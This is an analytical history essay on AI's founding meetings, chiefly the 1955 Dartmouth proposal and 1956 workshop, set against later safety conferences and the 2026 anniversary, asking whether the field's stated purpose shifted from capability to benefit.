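# Founding meetings of AI and the field's stated purpose, from Dartmouth to the safety conferences

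## How can a meeting state what a field is for?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of research on building machines that can do what people do with their minds, such as use language, solve problems and learn. Most histories date its founding to the summer of 1956, when a small group of mathematicians, engineers and psychologists met at Dartmouth College in Hanover, New Hampshire. Their funding proposal, written the year before, described what they hoped to make machines do but not what should follow if they succeeded. Half a century later, AI researchers began holding meetings where they discussed what the technology might do to people and wrote that the field should aim for beneficial outcomes. Governments began holding such meetings in 2023. The sequence of meetings is not enough on its own to show that the field's purpose changed.

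| Meeting | Date | Convener | Rough size | Document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth summer workshop | June–August 1956 | John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester, Claude Shannon | About 20 over the summer, three to eight on most days | Funding proposal of 1955 |
| Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, California | February 1975 | Paul Berg and fellow biologists | About 140 | Summary statement with safety rules for experiments |
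| Asilomar meeting on long-term AI futures | February 2009 | Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence | About two dozen | Short interim report |
| Puerto Rico conference on the future of AI | January 2015 | Future of Life Institute, a non-profit | About 80 | Open letter with a list of research priorities |
| Asilomar conference on beneficial AI | January 2017 | Future of Life Institute | More than 100 | 23 principles |
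| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, England | November 2023 | UK government | 28 governments and the EU, with companies and researchers | Bletchley Declaration |
| "AI at 70", Dartmouth | October 2026 | Dartmouth College | More than two dozen sessions | Recordings and new research |

The list includes the 1975 conference, which concerned biology, because AI researchers later took it as a model. The last column needs careful reading because the documents differ in kind. Four men wrote the Dartmouth proposal before the workshop met, to get money from a foundation. The 2017 principles went out as an open letter for others to sign, and governments negotiated the Bletchley text. The Dartmouth computer scientist Thomas Kurtz said there was "very little written record" of the summer of 1956, according to The Dartmouth (2023), the college's student newspaper. Anyone who wants to know what the workshop's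 participants thought the field was for therefore has to rely heavily on the earlier proposal.

### Capability, safety and benefit

A capability is something an AI system can do, whatever anyone uses it for. A program that plays chess better than any person has a capability, whether or not it makes the world better off. Two common terms describe very high levels of capability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system, so far hypothetical or claimed, that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Definitions differ enough that two people can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether AGI exists. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work.

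The terms used at the later meetings concern AI's effects and people's control over it. AI safety is research and practice that aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because people lose control of them. Alignment is the task of making a system pursue what its designers or users intend. Beneficial AI, which the meetings of 2015 and 2017 adopted as a goal for research, is AI whose effects are good for people. These goals are easy to confuse, but a system can meet one without meeting the others. A system that faithfully helps a fraudster is aligned with its user but benefits hardly anyone else, and a system that can do nothing is safe but not beneficial. A laboratory could therefore make progress on alignment without showing that its systems are good for people.

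### Professed, paid for, practised

A field has no central body that can state its official purpose. Someone who says that AI is for building machines as clever as people may be describing the aims stated in the field's documents, the work its funders pay for, or the work its researchers do.

The purpose of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop looks different depending on whether one considers the proposal, the later plans, the funding or what the participants did. In the proposal, the four organisers professed an interest in every feature of intelligence. By May 1956, McCarthy was writing to the Rockefeller Foundation that the group would concentrate on programming a calculator to form concepts and generalisations, though this might change once people arrived. The foundation helped to pay for the workshop, although its director of biological and medical research, whom McCarthy had approached, had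 been unsure whether there would be money for so visionary a project. At Dartmouth, the participants mostly talked, often with one of them leading a discussion of his own ideas.

A field's stated purpose is easy to find, but stating one takes little effort. Funding is harder to fake, but funders may have reasons they never publish, and recipients of a general grant decide how to use it. The Rockefeller Foundation, for instance, supported both the original Dartmouth meeting and the 2026 anniversary conference, whose hosts posed nearly opposite questions. Dartmouth's *"What Must Remain Human?" Conference* (2026) presents the anniversary as a turn away from the abilities of AI and towards "what humans must do in its presence". The sponsor's name alone therefore reveals little about the purpose of either meeting. The work itself is the most direct evidence, but it is also the hardest to summarise,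 because thousands of people do it and none of them speaks for the rest.

### What a founding meeting can be evidence of

People who cite the 1956 workshop use it for at least three different things, often in the same paragraph.

The best sources for what the participants intended are letters and notes from the time, followed by the memories of people who were there. In a note in the Stanford file archive SAILDART (1987), McCarthy recalled getting the idea for the Dartmouth meeting from a summer study on a defence topic. He thought that if several people worked on AI full time for a summer, they might make significant progress. He also recalled that Shannon had wanted a modest title for an earlier collection of papers the two men edited, and that many of the papers that came in seemed pedestrian to him. So this time he wished "to nail the flag to the mast". The note is good evidence of McCarthy's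 own ambitions, but he was remembering events from three decades earlier, and he only vaguely recollected whether he had heard the name "artificial intelligence" somewhere before. Judith Hertog, in Dartmouth's alumni magazine, reports a 2006 interview in which another participant, Ray Solomonoff, said he thought McCarthy had expected them to get something going by the end of the summer, then burst out laughing. Solomonoff was guessing, fifty years later, at what McCarthy had in mind.

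Others invoke the meeting as an authority for a position they hold now. In July 2026 two writers on opposite sides of the debate over regulation did so within three weeks of each other. Görgen (2026), in *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, compared the Dartmouth proposal with "We Must Act Now", a four-sentence statement that more than 200 economists and AI researchers had signed. He found confidence in the older text and urgency in the newer one, and argued for governing the technology while people still can. Jamison (2026), in *On AI's 70th Birthday, A Warning About Excessive Regulation*, noted that the US government was imposing restrictions on two companies in the same year as the workshop, called this an irony in AI's origin story, and drew the opposite lesson. The workshop's organisers were not writing about regulation, so each argument has to rest on its evidence about AI and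 law today. But the two pieces do show that the anniversary has enough prestige for both sides to want to claim it.

The remaining use is causal, meaning that the meeting changed the field's direction. Cade Metz, who wrote a history of neural-network researchers, told The Dartmouth that the workshop "set the goals for this field". His strong supporting evidence is that four participants went on to build AI laboratories at three universities (McCarthy at Stanford, Minsky at MIT, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon at Carnegie Mellon), and those laboratories drove research for decades. But a causal claim needs a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. The four were energetic and already interested in the subject, and Newell and Simon had a reasoning program under way before the summer began. They might well have built the same laboratories with the same goals without the workshop.

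Each of these uses needs its own evidence. A letter can prove what McCarthy hoped for without proving that anyone later cared, and a meeting may have had large effects that nobody there intended.

### Field-configuring events

Sociologists of organisations have a term for gatherings that do have such effects. Lampel and Meyer (2008), in *Field-Configuring Events as Structuring Mechanisms*, define field-configuring events as temporary gatherings, such as conferences, trade shows, contests and award ceremonies, that "encapsulate and shape" the development of professions, technologies, markets and industries. On their working definition, such an event

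- brings people of different professions, organisations and places together in one location;
- lasts from a few hours to a few days;
- leaves room for unstructured talk face to face;
- includes some ceremony;
- lets people exchange information and make sense of it together;
- yields contacts and reputations that they can use elsewhere.

The 1956 workshop barely meets the criteria in this list, read strictly. It lasted six to eight weeks, and *The birth of "A.I."* (2026), a post from Rauner Library, Dartmouth's archive library, describes a rolling series of talks and meetings with changing participants. The later AI meetings fit the criteria much better.

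Lampel and Meyer argue that what a gathering can do depends on its mandate. An event has a strong mandate when the key people in a field grant it formal authority, or when it has something close to a monopoly on legitimacy; their examples include the annual meetings of the American Bar Association. An event with a weak mandate is mainly a place to meet, where people talk, form cliques and start projects. The field may change as a result, but the participants never act as one body. Participants with a strong mandate can therefore come close to setting a field's purpose, while others can only propose one and see who adopts it. None of the AI meetings in the table had the power to bind the field's researchers, and even the declaration that governments signed at Bletchley had no legal force.

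A meeting's role also depends on the stage its field has reached. According to Lampel and Meyer, events in an emerging field tend to settle standards, definitions and key words, while those in a mature field tend to refine shared beliefs and include ceremonies that confirm what members already believe. The choice of the name "artificial intelligence" in 1955 fits the early stage, and a seventieth anniversary fits the mature one.

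Organisers often don't get the outcome they wanted from a meeting. Lampel and Meyer summarise a case by the sociologist Paul-Brian McInerney, about people who gave computer help to American non-profit organisations. One of them, Rob Stuart, called a three-day conference at Kykuit, New York, to launch a national strategy. The conference shaped the field, but not as Stuart had intended, because the foundation officers who attended moved their support from him to a rival group, Npower. In another of their cases, researchers quarrelled at two professional conferences in the 1980s over whether cochlear implants, which restore some hearing, should use one electrode or several. A third conference, hosted by the US National Institutes of Health and meant to set standards, resolved the dispute.

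If an event counts as field-configuring only when it shapes a field, then applying the label to a meeting assumes the influence one wanted to establish. People who use the idea do not always notice this problem. Studies of failure help correct it. *On Melting Summits*, an article in the Academy of Management Journal, examines why a series of United Nations climate conferences has not led to meaningful solutions. Official standing and large attendance evidently do not guarantee that a meeting will achieve its aims.

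The latest Dartmouth conference looks like a weak-mandate event. Dartmouth had announced a flagship gathering, "The Dartmouth Conference, Revisited", that would connect the founding vision of AI to a mandate for responsible innovation. The college's reports on the October event describe a varied programme and mention no joint declaration. In one session, covered in Dartmouth's *Short Takes From the AI at 70 Conference* (2026), OpenAI's head of national security policy, Sasha Baker, and a London scholar of drone warfare, James Patton Rogers, discussed autonomous weapons, export controls and who is responsible for a machine's mistakes. The discussion may influence the people who heard it, but it did not commit anyone to anything.

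### Founding accounts

Historians also worry about the choice of 1956 as the starting point. The writer of a founding account chooses one event, in retrospect, as a field's beginning, and the lessons drawn about what the field is depend on that choice. Psychology textbooks, for example, usually begin the science in 1879, when Wilhelm Wundt opened a laboratory at Leipzig, although William James had a room for experiments at Harvard by about 1875 and Leipzig's university did not formally recognise Wundt's laboratory until 1883. Starting with Wundt makes psychology a laboratory science, while starting with asylum doctors would make it a different subject with a different purpose.

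AI has the same difficulty. Kline (2011), in *Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, puts "birthplace" in quotation marks and uses unpublished archives to trace how the conference came about. He places it among related lines of work, above all cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener had named in 1948. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, takes the narrower view that AI's history, strictly interpreted, begins in 1955, when the term first appeared, which treats the naming as the founding. Dartmouth's *All Signature Events* (2026) says both that AI "got its name" seventy years ago and that it "was launched" at the college. The first claim is close to plain fact, but the second is an account of the field's founding from an institution with an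 obvious interest in it.

Dating the field's beginning to 1956, with a document about capability, makes every later mention of human benefit look like a change of purpose. Some of those mentions may be a return to earlier aims if the field began earlier and more widely.

### What would count as a shift

Suppose that the later documents do differ from the early ones. At least three things could have happened.

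Benefit may have replaced capability as the field's goal. If it had, statements of purpose would no longer treat capability as worth having for its own sake, and funders would reject impressive systems that were of no use to anyone. Above all, researchers would drop promising work because it would not help people. Even a few clear cases of this would be stronger evidence than any number of declarations.

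A new goal may have been an **addition** to the old one. The evidence would be new grants, teams, journals and careers devoted to safety or benefit while work on capability continued at the same pace or faster. A goal that receives a hundredth of the money is a real addition, but a small one. Conflicts between the two goals are the most informative. If developers sometimes delay a release because of a safety test, they are putting the new goal ahead of faster progress on the old one.

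It is also possible that only the **wording** changed. The documents would speak of benefit while budgets, topics and decisions stayed as they were, perhaps with old projects under new labels. In the first years, this is hard to distinguish from an addition to the field's purpose, because wording usually changes before funding does, so a fair test has to wait until some years after the document. A change in wording alone need not be insincere. The early researchers may have assumed that intelligent machines would do good and seen no need to write it down, so its absence from a funding proposal is weak evidence that they were indifferent to it. In that case, a later statement would spell out an old assumption.

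Dartmouth's anniversary year offers a small test of these distinctions. The college's line about turning from what AI can do to what humans must do implies that new questions replaced the old ones, but at Dartmouth, at least, the year's events included both. In June, the college marked the anniversary with a student competition in building AI projects, with six prizes of $1,000. In September, the mathematician David Mumford lectured on what large language models, the systems behind chatbots, might be missing before they can act with agency, a question about capability that the group of 1956 would have recognised. In October, Dartmouth's business school held a gathering in California on how AI is transforming strategy and operations.

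## What did the Dartmouth proposal of 1955 say AI was for?

McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a two-month study by ten people in the summer of 1956. The typescript is dated 31 August 1955, and the four organisers sent it two days later, according to Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, a history that draws on participants' notes and the foundation's file.

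The proposal by McCarthy and colleagues runs to 17 pages plus a title page. AI Magazine's 2006 reprint included the joint statement and four short biographies but left out the budget and the separate plans in which each man explained what he meant to do at Dartmouth. The joint statement is short and general, so the plans are the better guide to what the four thought they were making.

### A conjecture and four aims

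The organisers proposed to work from the conjecture that people can in principle describe learning and every other part of intelligence "so precisely" that a machine could simulate it. This assumes both that people could write down exactly what happens when someone learns, generalises or has an idea, and that such a description is enough for a machine to reproduce the performance. The claim about machines was fairly safe by 1955, since a programmable computer will carry out any completely specified procedure, given enough time and memory. The claim about description was riskier, and the organisers planned to assume it that summer rather than test it.

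The organisers wanted to find out how a machine could use language, form concepts and abstractions, improve itself, and solve problems "now reserved for humans". They thought a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of these in a summer. All four are capabilities, and the organisers did not say what the capabilities would be for. The last aim also shifts as researchers succeed, because a problem is no longer reserved for humans once a machine can solve it. *Conjoined Twins*, a history column in Communications of the ACM, concludes that if automating thought means programming what existing methods cannot achieve, AI's scope shrinks every time ordinary methods advance.

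Below the aims, the organisers listed seven aspects of what they called the artificial intelligence problem:

1. Automatic computers: existing machines might be too slow and small to simulate the brain's higher functions, but the main obstacle was that nobody could write programs that made full use of them.
2. Language: much of human thought may consist of manipulating words by rules of reasoning and conjecture, so that forming a generalisation means admitting a new word together with rules for its use.
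3. Neuron nets: researchers had partial results on how to arrange hypothetical neurons so that they form concepts, and needed more theory.
4. The size of a calculation: trying every possible answer to a well-defined problem is inefficient, so finding something better requires a measure of how complex a calculation is.
5. Self-improvement: a truly intelligent machine would probably do things that amount to improving itself, and some existing schemes for this deserved more study.
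6. Abstractions: someone should classify the kinds of abstraction and describe how a machine could form them from sensory and other data.
7. Randomness and creativity: creative thinking may differ from merely competent thinking by a dose of randomness, which intuition has to guide.

### Four plans for one summer

Shannon, who had developed information theory at Bell Telephone Laboratories, wanted to apply it to computers and models of the brain. One problem was how to compute reliably with unreliable parts, and how much redundancy that takes. He also proposed studying a series of mathematical environments, each with a model brain that adapts to it. He would start with simple environments that neither helped nor hindered the model brain, then work up in easy stages towards proving theorems, writing music and playing chess.

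Minsky started from a machine trained by trial and error, with a criterion of success and failure. Such a machine gets through a complicated environment only in "painfully slow steps" unless it can abstract. He wanted it to form sensory abstractions, which summarise what it detects, and motor abstractions, which connect its actions to changes it can detect. By pairing the two, the machine could predict the results of its actions. Over time it would build an internal model of its surroundings and test solutions there before acting. Minsky thought its actions would seem rather clever, even imaginative, to an onlooker.

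Rochester, who managed information research at IBM, wanted machines to show originality. He took from Kenneth Craik's book *The Nature of Explanation* the idea that thinking consists of building little engines in the brain that simulate the world and so predict it. On this view, when a problem has defeated everyone, the engine must be slightly wrong, and the thinker has to alter it in a way that does not follow from accumulated wisdom. Nearly all purely random alterations would be useless, so the thinker needs a hunch. The nearest Rochester could offer to a practical approach was an extension of the Monte Carlo method, in which a computer runs a few thousand random trials of a badly understood situation. A mathematician could then use the results to judge which factors to ignore in working out an approximate answer.

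McCarthy proposed to study language. He thought that trial and error applied directly to the senses and movements would never produce very complicated behaviour. People apply it at a higher level, by forming and testing conjectures, and they seem to use language to do it. English allows short arguments, can set up other languages within itself, and lets its speakers describe their own progress on a problem. If completely formulated, it would also have rules of conjecture as well as rules of proof. Every existing formal language lacked some of these properties. McCarthy hoped to construct a formal language that had them all and included notions such as physical object and event. He then hoped to program a machine that used this language to learn to play games well and do other tasks.

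Minsky and McCarthy saw the same flaw in plain trial and error, but Minsky proposed to fix it with an inner model of the environment and McCarthy with a language. Shannon wanted to begin with the simplest creatures, while McCarthy began with conjecture and self-reference, human abilities that simple creatures presumably lack. Shannon studied how to keep faults in the parts from spoiling the result, while Rochester wanted to make use of errors, suspecting that in the brain "a slight error in reasoning introduces randomness in just the right way". Minsky expected little trouble from these differences and, in a remark that Grace Solomonoff quotes, bet that by the time the project started the group would have "an unprecedented agreement on philosophical and language matters".

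Minsky hoped that by the summer of 1956 he would have a model of "such a machine" nearly ready to program. He meant his learner with the inner model. Hertog mistakenly attributes this hope to McCarthy, quoting it to show how optimistic McCarthy was. McCarthy's own plan promised much less, saying only that he hoped "to try to formulate" his language.

### To build or to understand?

One can read the proposal as an engineering programme to build machines that can do more, or as a scientific programme to explain thought. Quotations supporting either reading are easy to find.

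The proposal's four aims support the engineering reading, since all of them are things to "make machines" do. Its view that the chief obstacle was "our inability to write programs" supports that reading too. Rochester described his whole problem as how to "make a machine which will exhibit originality", and his biography mentions work on getting machines to do "tasks which previously could be done only by people".

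The conjecture itself supports the scientific reading, since it is about intelligence and uses the verb "simulate". The topics on language and creativity open with guesses about how people think. Shannon wrote of "brain models" throughout. Rochester reported work close to ordinary laboratory science. He had used a computer to test a theory of how the brain forms concepts, from the psychologist Donald Hebb's *The Organization of Behavior*. The first experiments had led to a revision of some details of the theory, and a second set was in progress.

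The two readings differ on a machine that solves a human problem by a thoroughly inhuman method. Engineers would count it as a success, but scientists of thought would learn little from it about people. Rochester came close to discussing this case when he described two reasonable routes to originality. Researchers could find out how the brain produces it and copy the method, or they could take a class of real problems that need originality and look for a program that solves them. He thought either would probably work eventually and did not know which would be quicker. He had mostly taken the brain route, because he felt it best to master all the relevant science before attempting such a hard problem. Rochester had used a computer for brain science more than the other three had, yet he treated that science as a means to building the machine. None of the four proposed comparing a program's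 behaviour with that of human subjects, which a theory of human thought would eventually need.

As written, the proposal's goal was to build intelligent machines, and understanding the mind was one means of doing so. *Conjoined Twins* traces AI to two promises, that computers would soon surpass human reasoning and that building artificial minds would shed light on human ones. The proposal makes neither promise in quite that form. The organisers did not predict that machines would overtake people, and although they used ideas about the mind throughout, they did not list understanding it better among their aims.

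A definition added to the proposal's typescript after the proposal was written seems to settle the matter in favour of engineering. The typescript now ends with a list of interested people, and a note at the head of the list defines the artificial intelligence problem as "making a machine behave in ways that would be called intelligent" if a human behaved that way. Only the behaviour counts, however the machine produces it. The list covers people who took part in the Dartmouth project or visited it, so McCarthy must have drawn it up after the summer of 1956. Grace Solomonoff quotes the definition alongside the proposal, but adds in a footnote that it is missing from Ray Solomonoff's copy. The definition is good evidence of how McCarthy saw the problem by then, but weaker evidence of what the four had in mind when they applied.

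### What the foundation thought it was paying for

The four organisers asked for $13,500, although the items in the typescript as transcribed add up to $13,000. McCarthy remembered the figure as $15,000 in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), and Hertog gives $14,000. Nearly two-thirds was for salaries, at $1,200 each for six academics and $700 each for two graduate students. Most of the rest was for travel, rent, a secretary and duplicating. The organisers were asking for a summer to think and talk, and the budget has no line for equipment or computer time.

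Robert Morison, the foundation's director of biological and medical research, made the decision. In a letter of 30 November 1955, quoted by the Rockefeller Archive Center, he offered McCarthy $7,500 for five weeks. He called the subject "this new field of mathematical models for thought" and said it was very challenging in the long run but "still difficult to grasp very clearly". He described the grant as "a modest gamble for exploring a new approach" and said his colleagues were hesitant to risk any substantial sum.

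Morison's phrase fits the scientific reading, since he wrote of models for thought and the passage does not mention machines that take over problems from people. The foundation's earlier grants may partly explain this. In the 1940s it had supported Norbert Wiener and the cardiologist Arturo Rosenblueth in studying feedback loops in the human body, which led Wiener to compare control in machines with control in living things. An officer in medical research would have seen a mathematical approach to thinking as the next step in that work. But the foundation also knew about machinery, having paid for Vannevar Bush's analog computer at MIT in the 1930s. Warren Weaver, its director of natural sciences, had written a book on communication theory with Shannon, but he supported the proposal with restraint and let Morison act as he saw fit.

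The organisers and their funder could therefore see the summer's purpose differently. The four organisers mainly wanted to make machines do things, while the man who funded them thought he was backing a theory of thought. The grant was so small that neither side needed to settle the difference.

### Does the programme rule out general intelligence?

If the proposal's purpose were purely scientific, it might have limited what AI could achieve. Correa da Silva (2025) argues in *Ethics through the Facets of Artificial Intelligence* that it did. He summarises the proposal as the study of observable features of intelligent behaviour through mathematical models, which researchers run on computers and check against "their biological counterparts". He concludes that such a programme "precludes" both general intelligence, by which he means a model fully equivalent to the living things it models, and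 superintelligence, a model that surpasses them.

If an experiment is meant to test whether a model behaves like a person, a superintelligent model fails because it performs far better than any person. A flight simulator would likewise be inaccurate if its simulated plane never stalled.

The weak point is Correa da Silva's summary, which adds a check against biological counterparts. The closest thing in the typescript is Rochester's testing of a brain theory, which was one strand of one organiser's work. Correa da Silva also writes that the organisers aimed to validate their conjecture, whereas they took it as their starting point. And he grants that when people use AI as a technology, they judge it by effectiveness and efficiency rather than by comparison with living things. If the proposal was mainly a plan for building capable machines, it set no upper limit.

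He has a better case on general intelligence than he makes. The conjecture is that, for each feature of intelligence, someone could make a machine that simulates it. It does not follow that one machine could simulate them all, just as having a champion in every sport does not mean that one person is champion of everything. So the organisers did not assert that general intelligence was possible. But they did not rule it out, and their phrase "a truly intelligent machine" suggests that they had a whole machine in mind as well as separate abilities.

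That phrase comes from the topic of self-improvement, the part of the proposal that is hardest to reconcile with a ceiling at the human level. Correa da Silva takes the topic to mean systems that adapt and evolve in response to their environment. He traces evolutionary computing to this topic, and machine learning to this topic together with neuron nets. His reading is possible, and Minsky's trainable machine would fit it. But the organisers gave the topic only three sentences and did not say what the machine would improve or how far it could go. Nothing in those sentences would make it stop at the human level. They also give too little detail to support reading the topic as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, though readers in the 2020s may be inclined to read it that way.

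Rochester's plan offers firmer evidence that at least one of the four was explicitly working towards machines that might do what nobody yet could. His example of a problem that calls for originality was one "for which no individual in the culture has a solution", perhaps a current unsolved problem in science. However, he meant to start with a limited class of problems, and beating people at one kind of problem is not superintelligence.

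### Uses, harms, labour and control

The four men named no use for AI in their plans, whether industrial, medical or military. The closest they came to a practical benefit was a convenience for programmers. Rochester complained that one sometimes had to attack a problem "in a very laborious manner" when a machine with a little intuition could have solved it directly.

The proposal gives harm about as much attention. Rochester considered how a run might be spoiled if a computer generated a random number once in every 10,000 steps and executed it as an instruction. He wrote that the result would probably be chaos until the machine tried something forbidden or stopped, ending the experiment.

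The Dartmouth proposal referred to problems "now reserved for humans" but did not say what the humans would do once machines could solve them. It also did not discuss how people would keep control of a machine that improved itself. Minsky's learning machine needed someone to give it a criterion of success, but he did not ask what would happen if they chose a bad one. Rochester wanted machines to have some independence from the people in charge, since he thought randomness would probably be needed to overcome "the shortsightedness and prejudices of the programmer".

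Görgen reread the proposal in July 2026 and wrote that all its concerns were technical and that it did not address what success would do to labour, the distribution of income or economic power. He did not blame the organisers. He thought the political economy of machines was outside the problem they believed they were solving.

His comparison was with the economists' statement, which the researchers Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). Its signatories wrote that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They listed large-scale job displacement and major gains in living standards among the possible results, and the statement had nearly 1,800 endorsements when Forbes (2026) reported on it.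 The signatories asked economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such AI and to build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer it in a direction that "complements humans and benefits society" (MIT Stone Center, *We Must Act Now*, 2026).

The two texts differ in what they leave out, but they also conflict on one point. The 1955 organisers wanted machines to simulate human intelligence and take on human problems. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's 2026 announcement, Brynjolfsson wanted people to guide AI "to complement humans rather than simply imitate them". A machine that did everything a person can do, leaving the person nothing to add, would meet the organisers' goal but not Brynjolfsson's.

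Comparing the 1955 application with the 2026 statement does not show how the AI field has changed, because economists organised the statement and the economy is their subject. The Associated Press' *Hundreds of economists say we must act now on AI's economic impact* (2026) reported that some computer scientists and executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed it, so some people in AI now accept the economists' framing. It would be fairer to compare the 1955 application with a modern grant application in computer science, which may also barely mention wages.

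The difference in genre also limits what anyone can infer from the proposal's omissions. An omission is informative when the writer had a reason to include the missing thing. Görgen seems to apply a similar rule, since he criticizes the gaps in the newer text much more harshly. The 2026 signatories called for guardrails without saying who would pay for them, and assigned no specific obligation to anyone. People who tell governments and companies to act can reasonably be expected to say who should do what. The four Dartmouth applicants wanted summer salaries, so they had to persuade an official that the subject was real and the group was good.

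In the passage of his letter that the Rockefeller Archive Center quotes, Morison, who read the application, worried that the field was hard to grasp. He did not ask what it was good for or whom it might hurt. So the proposal's silence about harms is decent evidence that neither side thought an application of this kind had to deal with consequences. It is weak evidence about whether the four proposers cared, since they said almost as little about benefits.

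Görgen goes too far, though, in saying that the organisers could not have foreseen the issue "because it was not a question of their time". Wiener, whose research the same foundation had funded, had already warned in print that automatic machines could put people out of work. Anyone in the field could have taken up the question, but the four organisers left it out of the proposal, which did not require it. Their letters and later writings are a better guide to what they thought about it.

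## Why is the 1956 workshop called the founding of AI?

In *The Dartmouth Conference*, McCarthy recalled that the Rockefeller Foundation's reduced grant of $7,500 came in December 1955. He thought this was remarkably quick, but by then most of the people he wanted already had firm plans for the summer. In hindsight, he would have tried to hold the workshop in 1957. He doubted that the group had spent even the $7,500.

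In May 1956 McCarthy told the foundation to expect eleven people, six of them for the whole period, but two of those six never came. Only McCarthy, Minsky and Ray Solomonoff, who worked for a small research company in New York, stayed throughout. Much of what is known about the daily business comes from Solomonoff's notes, which run from 22 June to his closing talk on 17 August. He listed 20 participants, identifying one only as another man's friend. Hertog describes how Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist at MIT, visited for a few hours to argue that the human brain is a Turing machine, the idealised computer Alan Turing described in 1936. She also quotes the mathematician Trenchard More, who recorded in the fifth week that McCarthy was growing more interested in a program that would write programs.

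### One working theorem prover and a few theories

Newell and Simon brought Logic Theorist, a program they had designed with J. C. Shaw of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force. It proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic. A program that generated every valid proof in turn would eventually reach the right one, but perhaps not in anyone's lifetime. Logic Theorist worked backwards from the theorem instead:

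1. It checked whether substituting terms in an axiom, or in a theorem it had already proved, would produce the target.
2. If not, it looked for a known result of the form "A implies the target" and tried to prove A.
3. If the target itself had the form "A implies C", it looked for a known result that A implies B, then tried to prove that B implies C.

These rules sometimes missed a proof that existed, but they made the search short enough for a computer of the 1950s. They were a practical answer to a problem raised in the proposal, the size of a calculation.

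For one theorem, the program found a neater proof than Whitehead and Russell's. The Dartmouth's *AI conference returns to College after 50 yrs* (2006) took this to mean that the program reasoned better than its own designers and so proved that computers could out-think humans, but one proof in elementary logic is weak evidence for that. The program did impress people at the time, though. Solomonoff told the newspaper that it had felt like magic to see a machine do what they had thought only humans could do.

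According to McCarthy, the only other result from a running program came from Arthur Samuel at IBM, whose program learned to play checkers. "Minsky and I had theories," he wrote. There was no real joint work and no report. People already working on AI mostly kept to their previous approaches. McCarthy also admitted that people who worked mainly on other things did not take up AI, which weakens the case that the workshop founded the field by recruiting for it.

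McCarthy credited the workshop with two direct scientific results. Minsky suggested geometry as a subject in which a program could use a figure to guide its reasoning. Rochester took the idea back to IBM, where Herbert Gelernter, a new PhD in physics, started work in September 1956 and had a program proving geometry theorems by 1959. McCarthy took the idea of list processing from Newell, Simon and Shaw. List processing stores data as chains of linked items that can grow while a program runs. In the autumn of 1958 he began Lisp, which became the main programming language of AI research for decades. The geometry program gave machines a new capability and Lisp made them easier to program, which were both aims of the workshop proposal.

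### How far McCarthy thought it was a beginning

McCarthy wrote his recollection to say how far the workshop was the start of AI. He had consulted no documents and interviewed nobody, and he said a proper answer would need a historian. He credited Turing with first proposing the use of stored-program computers for AI, in 1950, and Newell and Simon with beginning the first continuous work in 1954. He thought Newell deserved to be called the first professional in computer-based AI.

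McCarthy also listed older sources of the idea, including religion, philosophy and science fiction. He wrote that robots made good stories, but that a story needs ideas about the effects of robots, not about how to build them. This passing remark is one of the few places in the recollection where he mentions the effects of intelligent machines, and he treats them as a subject for fiction.

McCarthy credited Dartmouth with naming the subject and drawing attention to it. Engineers took notice at a meeting of the Institute of Radio Engineers in September 1956. When he and Minsky told Jerome Wiesner at MIT in the spring of 1958 that they wanted to start an AI laboratory, Wiesner responded with enthusiasm "rather than with a blank stare". Dartmouth plausibly helped, but Wiesner's answer also came a few months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, when there was more money for American science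 and more reason to approve new research.

The September meeting was a symposium on information theory at MIT. The psychologist George Miller later dated the birth of cognitive science to its second day, when Newell and Simon presented Logic Theorist. So the same program counts as a first step in two fields whose founding meetings were a few weeks apart: AI, which builds thinking machines, and cognitive science, which explains human thought.

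Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth, agreed with McCarthy in *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2006) that the workshop was not a conference in the usual sense. The participants did not agree on a general theory, a method or a choice of problems. Moor concluded that the field was launched by a shared vision that computers can be made to perform intelligent tasks. On that view, the proposal and its title deserve more credit than the workshop itself.

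### The name and the break with cybernetics

In 1955 people who wanted to build thinking machines had several names to choose from for their work. Cybernetics was the best known, automata theory was the most mathematical, and Newell and Simon called their own work complex information processing. McCarthy recalled in 1987 that he chose "artificial intelligence" because he wanted a bolder title than Shannon had allowed for their collected papers. In a review of a book on the history of AI, written at about the same time, he added that he had wanted to avoid any association with cybernetics. He thought its concentration on analog feedback was misguided, and he did not want to have to either accept Norbert Wiener as a guru or argue with him.

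A thermostat uses feedback. It measures the temperature, compares it with a setting, and switches the heating on or off to reduce the difference. Cyberneticians hoped to explain much of purposeful behaviour as feedback, often using continuous quantities such as voltage. McCarthy wanted machines that could state facts and reason from them, so he looked to logic and the digital computer.

He avoided the word "cybernetics" and Wiener himself more than he avoided cyberneticians in general. The list of 47 interested people that he drew up after the summer includes McCulloch, the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby and the physicist Donald MacKay, all prominent in cybernetics, but not Wiener. Other quarrels may partly explain the omission, because Wiener had broken off relations with McCulloch a few years before.

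Leaving Wiener out also made it easier to leave out his warnings about automatic machines, but McCarthy did not mention those warnings among his reasons, which were objections to a technique and to Wiener's personality.

McCarthy named the field after what its researchers hope to make, whereas a field like geology is named after what its researchers study. He saw this as the name's merit, and wrote in *The Dartmouth Conference* that people eventually accepted "the importance of expressing the long term goal in the name of the field". He added that the organisations that resisted the name longest had not contributed much to the subject. That argument is partly circular, since an organisation that refuses to call its work AI is less likely to get credit for contributing to AI.

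### Other places to begin

Several meetings before and after Dartmouth have a reasonable claim to be the start of the field.

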